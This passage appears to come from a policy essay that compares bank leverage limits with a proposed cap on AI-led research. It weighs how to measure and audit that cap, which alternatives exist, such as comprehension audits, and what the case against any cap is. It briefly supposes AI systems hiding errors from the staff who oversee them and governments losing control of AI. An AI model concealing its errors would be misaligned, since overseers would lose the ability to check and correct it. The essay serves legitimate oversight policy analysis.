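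The basic pressure is similar for banks and AI companies. A firm that accepts a limit gives something up immediately, while much of the benefit goes to others. In his September essay, Amodei warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", which would also fairly describe the banks' dispute over capital rules.

The comparison with leverage limits is weakest on measurement. Accountants audit both halves of a leverage ratio, but well-known economists still confused two different ratios when they blamed the SEC's 2004 rule. Research automation has no agreed unit or auditing standard, and the best outside estimate of it is very uncertain. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. With the same relative uncertainty, a bank's reported leverage of 20 could be 13 or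 30. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

Uncertainty in measuring research automation makes erosion of a limit more likely, but how much more depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that a developer broke the limit, a wide margin of error protects the developer. If the developer has to show that it complied, the same uncertainty gives it a reason to produce better measurements. Banks have long worked under something closer to the second arrangement, since they must report their own ratios in a prescribed form. An AI rule could use a similar arrangement even without a perfect unit of measurement.

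Some of the uncertainty will remain whatever the form, because AI changes what research people choose to do. For this reason, a reader of Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) Suppose AI makes small experiments so easy that the invented developer runs 50 more of them, all AI-led. The AI-led share rises from 26% to 51%, although people lead the same 74 tasks as before. It is more worrying if the share understates AI's role. AI might lead only ten tasks, but those ten could decide how the company trains its next model.

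Banks also have a long record of losses, while the harms of automated AI research are mostly forecasts. After Bear Stearns collapsed, SEC staff could identify particular mortgage securities and end the models' lenient treatment of them. A regulator of AI research would have no comparable evidence to act on, though expert opinion could partly fill that gap. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. But some of them doubted that anyone could define a useful red line, and one thought that making a line more concrete would make it less relevant to the real danger.

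Anthropic shares some of the doubt. The Decoder reported that the company called whether people could keep self-improving AI aligned with human aims "something we are least certain about". Developers will reasonably ask for proof of harm before accepting a costly cap, and for now nobody can supply much. If the forecasts are right, however, waiting for proof could be far more dangerous than it was with banks, because regulators were able to tighten capital rules after 2008, while a government that had lost control of an AI system might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

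A cap on AI research automation could become binding quickly, which would add to the pressure to loosen it. If a legislature had passed the 20% cap in February 2026, when Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research, it would have seemed generous, but at a steady pace it would have become binding by early July. Bank limits usually take years to become binding, which gives officials time to collect evidence. AI developers would be asking for relief before anyone had measured the cap's effects.

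The cap would also add more work as AI improved. Suppose each task takes a person one month unaided, half as long when AI collaborates and a tenth as long when AI leads. With 26 AI-led tasks, 64 collaborative ones and ten unaided, the developer needs about 45 person-months. Moving six tasks from AI-led to collaborative to meet the cap raises this to 47. But if AI could lead 80 tasks, with ten collaborative and ten unaided, the work would take 23 person-months without the cap and still 47 with it. A rule that added about 5% to the work when lawmakers passed it would then double it. A developer that had agreed to the cap in good faith might then fight hard to remove it.

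The small number of leading developers may instead make a limit harder to wear down. A regulator could place staff in a few companies far more easily than in thousands of banks, and Amodei, who heads one of the leading developers, is asking for limits. He also describes how competition for staff can push companies toward safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says rivals then take much more interest in that practice. Banks barely feel this pressure because few bankers choose an employer for its low leverage.

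Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that job candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also argues that Anthropic, by trying to lead on safety, draws its rivals into a race on capabilities too. Competition for staff probably protects easy, visible practices, such as publishing a risk report, better than it protects a cap that would stop researchers' own projects. With so few companies, if one got relief from the cap, the rest would quickly demand it too.

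Developers also compete across borders without a common minimum like the Basel standards. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help after an accident, but it would not stop a developer from arguing against its own cap on the grounds that foreign rivals have none.

### Protections and what they cost

Outside measurement matters most because the developer's models are the easiest part of the rule to bend. Auditors could rate a random sample of tasks by hand. If the true share is 26%, a sample of 100 tasks will typically have a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to show that the share is above 20%. With 400 tasks the margin is about four points, enough to show a breach. At two hours a task, each measurement would take 800 hours of skilled work, not counting time spent on disputes over borderline cases.

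Speed is harder to achieve. The share could rise by ten points during an 11-week assessment like METR's. Evaluators based permanently inside the company would be quicker, and Anthropic plans to admit some from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Giving an outside evaluator access does not by itself let the public check its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A regulator with a legal right to the data could still keep secrets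 from rivals, and would not depend on the company's permission to see it.

Some alternatives to the share would be easier to audit. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share of research spending, meaning the fraction spent on things like computing instead of staff. Accountants could verify that from a company's books, although the capital share would also rise if the company ran larger experiments.

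According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often convert loss to "perplexity". A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Each developer would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a matching milestone.

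In one respect this is closer to a leverage limit than the 20% cap is, because a bank must add capital before it grows and a developer would have to add understanding. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The limit would therefore have an exclusion built in from the start, since a developer could stay under it and put its effort into that stage.

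End dates on relief worked in 2021, partly because the largest banks had room to spare when the exclusion expired. An AI developer probably would not. If a government suspended the 20% cap for six months while the share rose from 26% to 51%, the developer would have to hand 31 tasks back to people when the cap returned, rather than six tasks at the start. By then it might not employ enough people who could do them. Relief would have to last only weeks, or cover only the tasks that AI already led when the relief began.

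A minimum set by statute is harder to change, as the 8% minimum for community banks has been so far. But legislators could choose a poor number that nobody can quickly correct. They could avoid this by writing into law the parts that should not change, such as outside measurement and the power to stop work, and letting an agency set the percentage within a range. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A weak federal law that blocked stricter state laws would loosen every state's limit at once.

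The easiest protection is to require anyone who changes the rule to publish their reasons, along with the share under both the old and new definitions. The invented developer would report 22% without safety research and 26% with it. The SEC never required such a comparison in public after 2004, which is partly why nobody can say exactly how much capital the models released. Calculating the second figure takes little extra work once a company has measured the first. Publishing reasons does make a rule change easier to challenge when courts can review it. Banks used gaps in the regulators' explanations to attack the 2023 capital plan, and developers could do the same.

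### The case against any cap

A cap on the share of research that AI leads may limit the wrong thing. A developer with AI leading 15% of its research and poor monitoring could be more dangerous than one at 40% whose staff check everything. Leverage limits survive the same kind of objection because they back up risk-based rules, but an automation cap would have no developed set of such rules to back up.

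Delay also has drawbacks, even for people who want some. Amodei, who is asking for a slower pace, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a cap delayed those cures by a year, some people would die who would otherwise have lived. The benefit of going slower is harder to count, though there is some evidence that companies can use the time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that delaying its next model helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

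The delay might also be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested a different limit, Amodei's waiting period, in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, because research continued with the previous model. A 20% cap has a similar gap, because AI could still do large parts of the other 80%. The exact numbers deserve little trust, since they come from one forecasting model of a process nobody has seen, but the reason for the short delays is sound.

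Häggström, who wants companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, would draw the opposite lesson. To him, a cap that permits a fifth of the dangerous activity would hardly be a safeguard. The cap's defenders would have to answer both him and the developers.

Bodkin and colleagues offer a more precise alternative, comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and how it works, and know its findings well, but they don't have to explain a model's internal workings better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, the research and any release that depends on it stop until they can explain the research. Repeated failures can suspend the whole unit's right to release anything.

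For the invented developer, this could stop different work than the 20% cap would. Suppose auditors examine ten of the 26 AI-led tasks and the staff cannot explain three. Those three stop and the other 23 continue. The cap would have returned six tasks to people, whether or not anyone understood them. Auditing the tasks that people nominally lead might reveal more failures, since AI already does large parts of most of them.

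The audits test how well staff understand the research, which plays a role similar to a bank's capital. A bank's equity absorbs losses that its models missed, and staff who understand the research have a chance of catching errors that the AI made or hid. Understanding is also harder to fake than a rating, although a team could cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme for leading AI developers that makes evidence of this understanding a condition of continuing work.

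A developer that wanted to weaken the audits could use the same five routes. It could lower the pass mark, exempt some kinds of research, or accept a written plan in place of a halt. It could also choose friendlier auditors, so the proposal requires auditors to be independent of the people whose work they examine. If understanding falls behind because AI produces more than anyone can read, developers will argue that the old pass mark has become unrealistic. They may well be right that nobody can meet it, but the limit is meant to apply in that situation.
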